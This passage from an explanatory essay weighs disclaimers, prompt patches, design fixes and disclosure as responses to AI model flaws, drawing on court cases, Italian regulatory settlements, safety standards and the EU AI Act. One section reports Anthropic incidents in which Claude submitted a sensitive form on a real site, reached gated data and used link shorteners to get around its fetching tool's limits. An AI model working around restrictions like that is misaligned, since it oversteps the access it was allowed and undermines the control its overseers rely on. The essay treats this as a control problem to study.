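The warnings were only part of why OpenAI won. Its expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations, and Walters did not dispute this. The court refused to treat OpenAI as negligent merely because it knew that ChatGPT made mistakes. The judge reasoned that such a rule would make any developer operating a model like ChatGPT liable for the model's errors, no matter how careful the developer was.

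Disclaimers don't protect some of the people whom errors hurt. Riehl was using ChatGPT, not Walters. A line under the input box might have made Riehl more careful, but it could not have protected Walters if Riehl had believed the answer. noyb similarly argues that a company can't use a disclaimer to escape its legal duty to keep personal data accurate.

Italy's competition authority has asked for better warnings and has also welcomed work on the flaw itself. It investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose only notice described replies as AI-generated and "for reference only" and had no Italian translation. The authority closed the case in December 2025 in return for commitments, which GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* lists. DeepSeek had 90 days to add permanent Italian banners below the input box and on the registration page, and to translate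 its terms. It also agreed to show an extra banner in conversations about sensitive subjects such as law, medicine and money.

DeepSeek also promised to reduce hallucinations by filtering its pretraining data carefully, post-training on specialised questions and answers, and letting the model consult reputable sources. GALA thinks the authority appreciated these promises because they address the cause. But none of the listed commitments sets a target for the hallucination rate or requires DeepSeek to publish one.

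The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced in April that it had closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and the operator of a chatbot service called NOVA AI. It found no infringement in any of the three cases. NOVA AI gives customers access to several other chatbots through one interface, so its operator can't easily retrain them. The operator agreed to make clear that the service only provides this access.

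DeepSeek told the authority that nobody has found a way to eliminate hallucinations. This is the strongest argument for warning people, even though general warnings have had little effect in experiments. But a company can still measure a flaw it can't eliminate. Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the information to answer, and a user who knew how their model compared could decide how much to check.

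### The order of safety measures

Safety engineers generally accept a warning in place of a repair only when neither a repair nor a physical safeguard is feasible. *MIL-STD-882C*, an older edition of the US Department of Defense's safety standard, lists four steps in order of preference: design for minimum risk, add safety devices, provide warning devices, and develop procedures and training. For a machine with an exposed blade, an engineer would first look for a design without the blade, then consider a cover, then an alarm, and finally a sign and training.

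The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, keeps signs, procedures and training as the last resort. According to AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, engineers should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic and critical hazards, the two most severe categories. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, which also cites an Air Force handbook, gives a stricter rule, under which engineers need a specific waiver to rely on them alone for such hazards. It also describes procedures as vulnerable to human error and staff turnover.

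The standard also limits what engineers can claim. It has a probability level, F, for hazards that are no longer present, and according to a briefing from the defence industry association NDIA, training and warnings cannot move a hazard to that level. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could say that an instruction had made a flaw rare, but not that it had eliminated the flaw.

American product-liability law similarly puts safer design ahead of warnings. The American Law Institute summarised that law in 1998 in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which many courts consult. If a manufacturer could reasonably have designed a risk out of a product, it generally can't rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. The person suing usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

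For an AI model, that might mean showing that retraining would have removed the flaw at an acceptable cost and without serious side effects. Retraining has a mixed record, so the developer would have many grounds to dispute this. The rule also applies only if the court treats the chatbot as a product.

The European Union's AI Act applies this ranking to high-risk systems. Under *Article 9*, as published on the European Commission's website, a provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. It must control the risks it can't eliminate, and give the organisations using the system information and, where appropriate, training. Some risk may remain, as long as it is acceptable.

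These duties don't apply yet. Providers were due to meet them from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The date is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. It is 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. One reason for the delay was to ensure that companies first had the necessary technical standards and guidelines, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

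Most ordinary chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, but a tool for screening job applicants generally is. A company that builds such a tool on another developer's model may have no access to the weights, so if the model has a serious flaw, the only real design change the company can make may be to switch models.

### Where a prompt patch fits

A prompt patch is hard to place in this order. It isn't a warning, because users don't have to read it or do anything. Whether it counts as a design change depends on what the developer is selling. ChatGPT includes both a model and a system prompt, so adding a line to the prompt changes ChatGPT's design. But a business that buys the same model through the API doesn't get that line, so for that business the design is unchanged and the flaw remains.

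A patch is like a workplace procedure: it controls a hazard that is still there, and it works only if the flawed model follows it. It therefore ranks below physical or technical safeguards, such as the cover on a saw, which works no matter what the blade does. It ranks above warnings to users because it doesn't rely on busy people to catch each error. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* similarly advises using deterministic controls wherever possible and treating system prompts as an additional layer of defence.

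Anthropic used a much stronger safeguard in October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

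Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). A model without a connection can't submit a form on a real website, so the tests no longer depended on Claude obeying a rule while Anthropic worked on the training. The company took this step even though it judged that the incidents had minimal impact.

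A barrier has to be complete to work this well. The limits in the fetching tool were also technical restrictions, and Claude found a way around them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers separate incidents in which models were told they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected them. Barriers also make a product less useful. Anthropic can do without live websites in its tests for a while, but an agent needs them to book a flight for a customer.

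### A disclosure test

A developer that uses an instruction instead of a repair should disclose what the flaw is, how often it still appears, which products have the instruction, and when a repair will come or why none is planned. Without the failure rate, businesses can't judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The table applies this test to a minor flaw and a serious one.

| What the developer should disclose | Goblins from GPT-5.5 in Codex | Harmful answers from Claude Fable 5.1 |
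|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Disclosed, with a detailed history | Disclosed in the system card |
| How often it still appears | Not disclosed | 0.47% of harmful test requests with the claude.ai prompt, 5.33% with no prompt |
| Which products have the instruction | Codex, whose prompt is public | claude.ai has it; API customers have to add their own |
| A repair date, or the reason for none | OpenAI cleaned the data for later models but gave no date | Anthropic advises API developers to add safeguards, which is not a repair |

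OpenAI does no real harm by omitting the failure rate. Few people would choose a different coding tool because of an occasional out-of-place "goblin", and if a developer published rates for every verbal tic, the important ones would be harder to find. For a flaw this small, naming it and saying where the instruction applies is enough. OpenAI could complete the disclosure with one sentence explaining that it would rather wait for the next model than retrain GPT-5.5 to fix its use of one word.

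Harmful answers call for much more detail. An overall rate can hide a bad result on one subject, so a company that runs a service for teenagers would want separate figures for child safety. Anthropic did publish some. API customers would also need to know whether to expect a retrained model, because if none is coming soon, they can invest in their own filters or choose another model.

Full disclosure doesn't make a serious flaw acceptable. People hurt by a harmful answer will seldom have read the system card, and many won't have used the model. If a flaw could contribute to someone's death, the developer should also restrict what the model can do, filter its output or retrain it, and withhold the product if none of these reduces the risk enough.
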